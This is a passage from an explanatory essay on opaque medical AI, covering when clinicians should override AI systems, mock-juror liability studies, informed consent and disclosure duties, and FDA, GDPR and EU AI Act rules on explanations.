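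The rule reduces errors only if the colleague is good enough at disputed cases. Following the system gives the right answer in 120 of the 170 disputes, so the colleague must be right in more than 71% of them to do better. A doctor who is right in 85% of all cases may fall short of this, since disputed cases are probably harder than average and the colleague may make the same mistakes as the first doctor. A further test would often settle the matter better.

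But Kempt and Nagel are also concerned with responsibility. A colleague can discuss her reasons and answer for her advice, which the system can't do. For a similar reason, one patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* denied that AI could give a second opinion at all. He compared its output to a heart monitor reading, and thought a second opinion had to come from another doctor or scientist.

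In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some highly experienced clinicians described consulting AI when they were still unsure whether a mole was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether this was like asking an expert, an equal or a less expert colleague. Which comparison fits should depend on how well the system and the clinician each perform on such moles. A clinician who treats a more accurate system as a less expert colleague will override it too often.

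Chan gives the doctor more freedom. If she still disagrees with the system after consulting a colleague, he thinks she may follow her own judgement, because patients are entitled to her honest professional opinion. She could also tell the patient about the disagreement and let the patient decide. Both options respect the doctor's duty to be honest, but neither makes her more likely to be right. She can honestly say that she sees no tumour and also tell the patient that the system is right in most such disputes.

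### How jurors judge a missed brain bleed

Chan also warns that people may call a doctor irresponsible if she overrides a system and turns out to be wrong. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking 1,334 members of the public to act as jurors in imaginary lawsuits. The radiologist missed a brain bleed in one case and a chest abnormality in the other, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

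The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either did or did not learn how often the AI made mistakes. The table gives the results for four versions of the brain bleed case.

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
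| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants knew how often its all-clears were wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Participants blamed the radiologist much more for the same mistake when the AI had caught it. This is partly reasonable, since a flag gives a radiologist a reason to look again. Bernstein suggests that people also tend to assume AI is always right. Telling participants about the AI's errors reduced the blame, so a radiologist who has to defend an override would benefit from good data on the system's false alarm rate.

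Jurors also see a biased sample of overrides. In the first example, a doctor who always trusted herself would be wrong in 120 disputes and right in 50, but only the patients in the 120 would have reason to sue. Even a doctor who overrode the system only when she was probably right would be taken to court just for the cases she got wrong.

Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag, after which the patient received a drug that made the bleeding dangerous. When she read the scan once, with the AI's result in front of her, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) found that she had failed in her duty of care. When she read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% (74 of 140) did.

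The experiment does not show whether participants were impressed by the second reading or by the radiologist forming her own view before she saw the AI's. It also does not show that reading twice prevents mistakes, since she missed the bleed in both versions. If hospitals required two readings of every scan mainly to protect themselves in court, they could lose much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

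Fear of blame may also affect patients who never go to court. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the co-author Grayson Baird says that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. Suppose a radiologist is 90% sure that a flag is false. If she dismisses it and is wrong, a jury will probably side against her. If she accepts it and is wrong, the patient has another scan, which few people would sue over. Accepting a false flag can also do serious harm when the possible bleed decides whether a stroke patient gets a clot-dissolving drug, but nobody may ever find out that the flag was false.

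An earlier experiment had more reassuring results. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 adults in the United States to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted the advice. When it recommended unusual care, they did not show similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected the advice and provided standard care.

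That second result is surprising, because courts usually compare a doctor's conduct with accepted practice. Some lawyers had therefore expected doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Tobia and colleagues concluded that liability was unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI and might even encourage it. Bernstein's results also show that following the AI tends to be safer for the doctor, but they show more clearly the disadvantage that a doctor may follow it even when she has good reason not to.

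The participants in all these experiments read short summaries. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, discuss the case and receive instructions from a judge, any of which might change the figures. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what doctors and their insurers have reason to fear than of how trials will end.

### Moving liability to hospitals and developers

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician cannot transfer her accountability to an AI system, because the system is incapable of ethical judgement. She could still share accountability with the hospitals that choose the systems and the developers that build them, since both can answer for what they did.

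The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, wants the law to reflect this. In June 2026 it adopted policies stating that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. That autumn it published a framework dividing responsibility among doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. The AMA argues that doctors can't be the safeguard against every harm from AI when other people make many of the decisions about building and introducing it, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. In the framework, the AMA also criticises indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These contract clauses can make a customer cover the seller's legal costs.

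In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the AMA also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It wants hospitals, insurers and technology companies that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors that result.

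The AMA's strongest argument is about errors a doctor cannot catch. A system might rank an emergency patient as less urgent without the doctor knowing, or base a plausible recommendation on an outdated diagnosis that she cannot check. Holding her liable for such an error would not prevent the next one, whereas the developer or hospital might be able to fix the cause. At present, a developer may be able to avoid liability by contract. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving a program that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

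The AMA's two positions are in some tension. If doctors insist on keeping the final decision, patients can reasonably expect them to answer for it. The AMA can reply that a doctor should answer for what she could have judged and not for hidden faults, but opacity makes the two hard to tell apart. When a system misses a tumour that was faintly visible on the scan, a court would have to decide whether the doctor should have caught it, as courts already do in malpractice cases.

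Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how well systems perform, because hospitals struggle to find flaws in opaque systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. But a developer may not know that a hospital has replaced its scanners, and a hospital may not know that an update has changed the software. If only one of them is liable, the other has less reason to share what it knows.

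Doctors who do not use AI might eventually face liability too. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that using AI may become part of the standard of care, the level of practice the law expects of a reasonable doctor. Ignoring an accurate system would then be like failing to order a routine test.

Protecting doctors from liability when they use AI as intended could further discourage them from overriding it when they should. The law would protect a doctor who followed a mistaken recommendation, but it might not protect one who rejected a correct recommendation for a good reason. Since jurors also judge overrides harshly, a doctor would have little incentive to act on a decisive fact the system had missed. Legislators could reduce the imbalance by also protecting a doctor who formed her own view first and recorded a specific reason for departing from the system, such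 as a lump that did not appear on the mammogram. A court could assess that reason without knowing how the system had reached its output.

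## Informed consent when nobody can explain the recommendation

A doctor who decides to follow an AI system's recommendation still needs the patient's informed consent, which is permission from a patient who knows the relevant facts about the treatment. If nobody knows why the system recommended an operation, it may seem that no patient could know enough to give that consent.

### What doctors have to tell patients

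*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the best-known American case on informed consent, concerned a young man who had surgery for back pain without being told that it might paralyse him. A federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose every material risk, meaning any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably give weight to in deciding whether to go ahead.

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, explains that about half of US states use this patient-based standard, while the others require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would. Under both, courts mostly consider whether the doctor described the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, the alternatives (including doing nothing), and the risks and benefits of each. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures. A patient who sues must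 also show that an undisclosed risk occurred and that she, or a prudent person in her place, would have chosen differently had she known about it. Someone who learns afterwards that AI guided a successful operation would therefore have no informed consent claim.

A patient might want three kinds of information about an AI system, and opacity affects them differently.

| What the patient might want to know | What the doctor needs in order to say it | Does opacity prevent it? |
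|---|---|---|
| That AI took part, and in what role | Knowledge of how the hospital uses the system | No |
| How well the system performs | Test results, ideally for similar patients | No, though it makes gaps in the testing harder to spot |
| Why it recommended this for her | A faithful account of what produced the output | Yes |

When courts assess informed consent, they don't usually consider whether the patient was told how a recommendation came about. A patient can learn the likely benefits and harms of an operation from trials, just as she can for a drug whose mechanism is unknown. She can therefore give legally valid consent even when nobody can explain the recommendation. It is less clear whether doctors owe patients more than the law has traditionally required.

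### Cohen's reading of US law

Cohen imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends removing the prostate instead of monitoring the tumour. The doctor explains the operation and its risks, but doesn't mention that she relied on an AI system's analysis of his records. Cohen concludes that, in most cases like this, the doctor has not breached the law of informed consent. Doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last thirty patients, and nobody expects them to list these influences.

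A doctor's silence about using AI is harder to defend if the system resembles a substitute doctor. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient had asked for a particular surgeon, but two colleagues operated while that surgeon was off duty. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that patients have a right to know who will operate on them. Cohen thinks the comparison is strongest where a doctor adopts a system's output automatically. But he notes that patients have firmer expectations about who will perform their surgery than about who will contribute to a recommendation. He sees a better case for liability if a hospital uses AI to cut costs, or if a patient asks about AI and the doctor falsely denies using it.

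To test whether opacity alone should matter, Cohen imagines a doctor who chooses treatments by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any reasonable patient would want to know. But relying on the toy is objectionable because the doctor has no grounds for thinking it works, whereas she may have good grounds for relying on a tested AI system. This suggests that doctors should have to disclose their reliance on AI only if evidence of its reliability is missing. Cohen asks why the law should not then simply require the evidence. That would protect patients better, since few could judge what to do about an untested system.

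Cohen also doubts that doctors should disclose their use of AI whenever they are unsure whether it matters. Long disclosures make serious risks harder to notice, and drawing attention to AI may lead patients to reject advice that would have helped them. In *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, Cohen and Slottje (2024) suggest shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together, as a way forward.

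### The proposed disclosure rule and state laws

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, draws a different conclusion from similar cases. It opens with a patient whose trusted doctor says that an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later the patient discovers that an algorithm had ruled out cancer. Rodriguez argues that the algorithm's role is a material fact under *Canterbury*, because courts already treat a trainee's part in care, or a hospital's decision to send a scan elsewhere for reading, as relevant to consent.

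Rodriguez proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule. Doctors would have to disclose their use of AI once it is more than a background tool and plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. They would not have to explain how it works, let patients veto it or offer care without it, so a doctor could comply while using an opaque system.

Deciding what counts as a meaningful part is difficult. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, the program's score determined whether a second radiologist would read a mammogram. A woman might care more about losing that second reader than about a mark on the image that her radiologist looked at and dismissed. The rule also leaves out how well the system performs, which would help her most in deciding. If her doctor says only that AI was involved, she may trust the result too much or too little.

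Some states already require disclosure. Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. It counts recommendations based on a patient's medical record as diagnostic use. Texas House Bill 149, in effect since January 2026, requires providers who use AI in relation to a health service or treatment to disclose that use by the day they first provide the service or treatment, with more time in an emergency.

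California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since January 2025, is narrower. If generative AI writes a message to a patient about clinical information, the message must include a notice that AI wrote it and instructions for reaching a person. A message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed is exempt, and the law doesn't cover a risk score that only the doctor sees. None of these three laws requires the doctor to give the system's error rate or the reasons for its recommendation.

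### What patients and the public want

*Canterbury* refers to a reasonable patient, so surveys seem relevant to what doctors should disclose, though they may not settle it. *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, by Briody, Singh and colleagues, reports that 96% of respondents wanted to know if AI was used to interpret their scans. Just over half (53.4%) preferred to give consent in writing, and 33.6% preferred to give it verbally. The questionnaire was voluntary, so people with strong views may have been more likely to answer, and it came from a single centre.

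Earlier research asked people to choose between explanations and accuracy. In 2021, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported on British citizens' juries with 36 members in total, who spent five days hearing evidence and discussing imaginary AI systems. The juries put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and for kidney transplants, but not for criminal justice. In 2022, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues published seven studies with 2,475 participants. They found that scarcity and high stakes both made people value interpretability more, although scarcity also led people to choose accuracy when they had to pick between the two.

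These results are compatible. A patient may want to know that AI read her scan, prefer an explanation if there is one, and still choose the more accurate system. People may also want someone else to judge a system's accuracy. In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, patients thought checking reliability was the doctor's job, not something they could or should do themselves. They wanted the doctor to help them work out whether an implanted defibrillator would suit their lives.

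People may also want to know something that would not change their decision. Cohen suggests giving people descriptions of a recommendation, with AI mentioned in only some of them, and comparing how many accept it. The results would not settle whether doctors must disclose their use of AI, because "reasonable" is partly a moral standard. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, points out that in a homophobic society many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but this would not oblige the doctor to disclose his sexuality.

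### Warning patients about the risks of AI

Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, argues that doctors sometimes have to disclose particular dangers of opaque systems. He takes from the British case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) the view that even an unlikely harm may need disclosure if a reasonable person would consider it important, and he applies this view to three risks.

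The first is an input attack, in which someone alters a few pixels of a scan so that the system classifies healthy tissue as malignant. The change can be invisible to a doctor and leaves the software untouched. Hatherley replies that the likely motive for such attacks is insurance fraud, and that simple detectors catch them very well. He adds that nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, although it has shut down operating theatres. Unless attacks on patients become more common, these seem good reasons not to mention input attacks before an ordinary scan.

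Kiener's second risk is bias. Doctors are biased too and don't have to tell patients so, but Kiener argues that patients already know people are biased and may assume machines are impartial. Hatherley considers it a double standard to require disclosure of only the machine's bias. A stronger reason for disclosure is that hospitals can measure a system's errors by group. Suppose tests show that a program misses 10% of cancers in White women and 20% in Black women. A Black woman whose scan it has cleared would reasonably want to know that, even though nobody has a comparable figure for her doctor. *Race in the Machine* argues for disclosure when obstetricians and other providers consult AI that is likely to encode racial inequities.

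The third risk is a mismatch between the patient's circumstances and a system's assumptions, as when the pneumonia network rated asthmatics as low risk because they usually received intensive care. Doctors don't normally warn patients that the research behind their advice may be flawed, but Kiener thinks a personalised prediction is different because a doctor who presents it as tailored to the patient should also say how it could fail to fit her. Such a warning is most useful if it leads the patient to mention something the system may not have accounted for.

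### Hatherley's case against a general duty

Hatherley denies that doctors do wrong merely by not disclosing that they use AI. He limits this claim to locked systems that support a doctor's decision, and leaves open whether disclosure would be wise. He argues that a system's risks are either too small to mention or serious enough that the hospital should fix them before using the system. Asking patients to accept a serious risk, he argues, would let hospitals and developers avoid responsibility for an unsafe product. Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London similarly warn in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Bioethics Today) that consent cannot make up for AI that falls short of proper standards.

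The warning is sound, but Hatherley's two options leave out a large middle ground. Regulators approve many drugs with rare but serious side effects, and doctors tell patients about those effects because some patients would rather not take the risk. Likewise, an AI system can be good enough for a hospital to use and still carry a risk that matters to a particular patient.

Hatherley also argues that disclosure would not solve the problem of opacity. A doctor who discloses that she used an unexplained recommendation still cannot explain it, and if she has nothing else to tell the patient, she has probably given it too large a role. This is right, but disclosure could still help the patient. If two doctors who relied on the same program both recommend surgery, the patient may think their opinions are independent, and she can find out otherwise only if they tell her.

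### Reasons that fit the patient's life

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, think patients are owed more than facts about a system. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter born. An algorithm designed to maximise years of life weighted by their quality recommends palliative care. Her doctor, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy, but recommends palliative care because the algorithm does better than doctors on average.

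Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a treatment should fit the patient's values and that she should be able to see why it does. A good track record isn't enough, even one of judging her values correctly. Suppose a doctor with thirty years' experience knows what is best for a patient and tells her "Trust me". She has good reason to believe him, but he has still taken over a decision that was hers. Gerdes (2025) describes a risk of "double paternalism" with opaque systems, in which the doctor follows the AI and the patient follows the doctor.

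Explaining how the algorithm works would not necessarily solve this, since it might have reached a suitable recommendation in a way that means nothing to Alice. Muralidharan and colleagues propose a second program that suggests reasons for the recommendation, whether or not the algorithm used them. One reason might be that chemotherapy would add only six months of life, with moderate discomfort. Bob would check this against the medical evidence. Alice could then say that six more months is exactly what she wants, and choose chemotherapy.

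Under this proposal, the patient answers the right question, but she could be misled about the facts. As Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge, the algorithm may have recommended palliative care because it predicted that chemotherapy would not keep Alice alive until the birth. In that case, if she reads in the second program's output that she would gain six months, she may accept months of discomfort for a birth the algorithm predicted she would not live to see. Bob's check helps only if he can estimate her survival about as well as the algorithm can. Showing Alice the algorithm's own predictions for each treatment would be safer.

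Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct also helps people contest it more than transparency does. That is doubtful when the decision is wrong. The vegan patient with thalassaemia could challenge his fatigue score only because he knew that his diet had raised it. If he had been given a plausible reason that played no part in the score, he might have looked for the wrong mistake.

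### Refusing AI or asking for another opinion

In 2020 Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. One of their grounds is that patients may act on rational concerns about society's future, such as a few companies coming to control diagnosis. Hatherley distinguishes a weak version of the right, which covers only decisions made entirely by AI, from a strong version, which covers any use of AI.

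Hatherley objects that people have rational concerns about many things in medicine, including how insurers manage care, and can't opt out of all those things. Once AI was built into ordinary scanners, hospitals would also have to keep separate equipment for patients who refused it. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right to refuse but rejects rational concern as its basis, because someone would have to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was rational.

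Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, admit that a patient who refuses AI avoids its errors but also loses its benefits, and does nothing to correct those errors. They therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which could come from another, independent AI system.

Agreement between two systems is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each system gets 80 of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same patient in roughly six cases, and fewer than 1% of the diagnoses they agree on will be wrong. If they learned from similar records and share 60 of their errors, about 6% of the diagnoses they agree on will be wrong. A patient would need to know how the systems were built and tested to tell which figure was more accurate.

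Ploug and Holm also defend a right to contest a diagnosis. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), they say that contesting one requires information about the data a system uses, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work is divided between the system and the staff. Hospitals could provide most of this information for an opaque system. In *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022), they turn the idea into 14 specific requirements.

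### A biopsy that the doctor cannot explain

Suppose a program marks a spot on a woman's mammogram and recommends a biopsy, but her radiologist sees only ordinary tissue there. In the past year the program did this for 400 women at the same hospital. All of them had biopsies, which found cancer in 32. (The case and its figures are invented.) The radiologist could truthfully tell her:

"A computer program has marked a spot in your left breast. I've looked at it and can't see anything suspicious, and I don't know what the program reacted to. But when this happened to other women here, about 8 in 100 turned out to have cancer. We can do a biopsy, which means taking a small sample with a needle. You may have some bruising, and there's a small risk of infection. Or we can repeat the mammogram in six months, but if this is cancer, it will have had that time to grow. I would have the biopsy, but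 some women would prefer to wait."

She learns from this that AI was involved, how well it has performed in similar cases, and what her options are, which is probably all that *Canterbury* requires. She can also judge how each option fits her values, since she knows how much she would mind a needless biopsy and how much she fears missing a cancer. Her consent would be informed even though nobody could explain the recommendation.

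The patient may still ask why the computer picked that spot. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Between AI law and patient reality*, even experienced clinicians often can't give an answer to such questions that is both accurate and useful. Here the radiologist can only repeat that she doesn't know.

Suppose the woman mentions that she once had a benign lump removed from that breast. The program might have reacted to the scar. If 20 of the 400 women had similar scars and none had cancer, that would be only mildly reassuring, because a group of 20 would contain no cancers about 19% of the time even at the usual 8% rate. If the radiologist knew that the program had reacted to the scar, she could judge whether the scar itself looked suspicious.

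A second radiologist may not help much either, because when nothing is visible at the spot, they can only confirm that people see nothing there. That was also true of the 32 women with cancer. If the first radiologist had seen an irregular mass, the second could have looked at it and disagreed about what it was.

The biopsy result may also be harder to interpret. When a radiologist has seen a mass, she can check whether the sampled tissue accounts for it, and repeat the biopsy if it doesn't. If this woman's sample contains only normal tissue, the program may have been wrong, or the needle may have missed what the program detected. The radiologist can offer another scan in a few months, but she can't tell the woman that the biopsy has explained the mark.

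## What the law asks for: proof of performance or reasons

A radiologist may be using a mammogram-reading program lawfully even if she cannot explain why it marked a particular spot. Before a company may sell such a program to hospitals, regulators require evidence of safety and performance, not a reason for each output. But if a company turns away a customer in the EU because of a computed credit score, she has a right to know how her data led to that score, even if the scores are usually correct.

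### How the FDA reviews AI devices

The FDA regulates most software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) describes three routes to market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and 510(k) is based on equivalence to a product already on sale. Of the 1,614 AI authorisations up to June 2026, 1,553 (96%) went through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. None of these routes requires a company to explain individual outputs.

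A De Novo authorisation creates a category that later products can enter through 510(k), and 22 of the 40 had already led to 181 further clearances. Alshahrani also cites research by Muehlematter and colleagues, who traced many AI devices back through earlier products to ones that contained no AI. Equivalence to a product without AI is weak evidence of how a learned system will perform.

The testing is often limited. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) examined the public documents for 717 radiology devices. Companies had tested 33 of them (5%) prospectively, 208 (29%) clinically, and only 56 (8%) with a human operator, although people use most such devices alongside their own judgement.

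These figures may understate the evidence. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's reviewers consider whether a company's studies suit the device's intended use, and the public summaries omit most of what a company may submit. But this means that a hospital that wants to rely on a system's record instead of an explanation may not be able to see that record.

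FDA guidance from December 2024 also partly addresses Stier's worry about software that changes after its trial. A developer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, make those changes without a new application.

### Software whose basis a clinician can review

In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the FDA's hands altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

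- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings and genetic sequences.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

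The fourth condition makes the lighter regime depend on explainability. Congress leaves it to the doctor to check the grounds for a recommendation when she can, and otherwise the company generally has to satisfy the FDA.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Critics had complained that the 2022 version imposed limits with no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The conditions have not changed, but the FDA now applies the third more leniently. It still thinks software should normally offer a professional several options, but it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

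The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives examples of where this leniency ends. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify. If the same program predicted trouble within the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight, because the doctor would have too little time to review its basis. A sepsis alarm counts as a medical device for the same reason, even if the basis for its alerts is clear. A program that reads mammograms is also a device, even if a doctor could follow every step of its calculation.

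It is less obvious what a doctor must be able to review. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, whether or not the software is proprietary. Most of this is evidence of reliability and would be the same for every patient. But the FDA also recommends giving the doctor relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data, and says it helps to show how the software applied its logic to that patient. A company that supplied only the general information would leave the doctor relying on the software's track record, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth condition.

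An opaque system might still qualify. In the transcript of a public FDA briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official says software built on a large language model may meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables independent review. Suppose such a program recommends a drug and cites a passage from a treatment guideline. The doctor can read the passage, check whether it applies to her patient and, if it does, adopt the reason as her own without knowing how the model arrived at it.

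The exemption's obvious weakness is that a doctor who can review a bad recommendation may still accept it, as some clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did even when shown heat maps. London could fairly object that a readable program can reach doctors without any trial, while an opaque competitor with good trial results has to go through regulatory review. The exemption makes most sense for software that matches patients to published guidelines, because doctors can check the program's recommendations against the guidelines themselves.

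### The ruling on a ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect them, including the right under Article 15 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The rules can therefore apply to the scoring company even when the lender is the one that refuses the loan.

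Most medical uses of AI fall outside these rules as long as a doctor makes the decision. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many advocates of explainable medical AI overlook this and treat the use of an unexplained tool as automated decision-making. The distinction would matter less if the doctor approved every output without looking, because she would then resemble a lender who just follows the score.

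In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the firm had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, or properly explained why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the firm had to do.

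According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because it is not an intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

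Muralidharan and colleagues propose a second program that suggests good reasons, whether or not the first program used them. This would probably fail the test because of the word "actually". Counterfactuals are more promising, since a company can find them without understanding its system. But each would tell the customer only one way she could have passed, and it is unclear how many it would take to describe the principles a neural network applied.

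The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal one must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Twelve days after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit-scoring firms about what customers can demand.

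### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act requires both performance and reasons from two groups of systems it classes as high-risk. The first, listed in Annex III, includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, welfare and policing. The second is AI in products that already have to meet the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, including many medical devices.

| Article | What it requires | Who benefits directly |
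|---|---|---|
| 13 | A system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, with instructions that state its accuracy and known limits | The organisation using the system |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits and override it | The staff overseeing it |
| 86 | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected |

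As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so developers still have little official guidance on how much transparency Article 13 requires.

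It is less clear whether Article 86 of the AI Act can be invoked now. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, the general date for the Act, and it is not in the chapter on high-risk systems. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, so anyone who invoked it now would have to argue that a system can count as high-risk before the rules for such systems apply.

Article 86's right to an explanation does not cover AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Even once the article takes full effect, a woman whose mammogram was flagged by an opaque system generally could not use it, though she could if such a system refused her welfare. The obligations for medical devices may also become lighter. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, reports that the amended Act requires the European Commission to specify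 which requirements can be limited for AI in regulated products.

An agency could often comply with Article 86 while using an opaque system. It could tell a claimant that the system had marked her file for checking and that a clerk had then found no signature. But if the clerk had merely followed the system, the main element of the decision would be the system's score, and the agency could tell her little else.

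### Eric Loomis and the undisclosed risk score

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

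Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process. He couldn't check whether the scores were accurate, because the company kept its formula secret, and he said the scores described groups of offenders and not him. He also objected that COMPAS considered his sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It noted that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the scores. The trial judge also had other reasons for the sentence, and said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

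The court nevertheless required future reports to include warnings to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies suggest the program may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. The reports must also say that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers designed it for decisions after sentencing. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

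The court required reasons from the judge but not from the program. This solution depends on judges following it reliably. If the other reasons fully determine the sentence, the score adds nothing to it, but if the score made the sentence harsher, part of the punishment has no explanation that Loomis could challenge. Despite its warning about validation, the court also let judges consider the scores without local proof of performance, which makes the problem worse. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

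Another American court was less willing to accept a secret formula. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas considered a program that Houston's schools used to rate teachers, some of whom could lose their jobs over low scores. The teachers could not check their scores, and the judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The judge left the school district free to keep the formula secret, but suggested that it might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The two sides settled before trial.

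### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The Dutch government used the SyRI system to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It could combine up to 17 categories of personal data from different agencies, including records of work, debts, housing and benefits. If a person's data matched a secret risk model, the system produced a report marking them as worth investigating. Officials used it in particular, mostly poor neighbourhoods and did not automatically tell residents when it flagged them.

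Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on that right.

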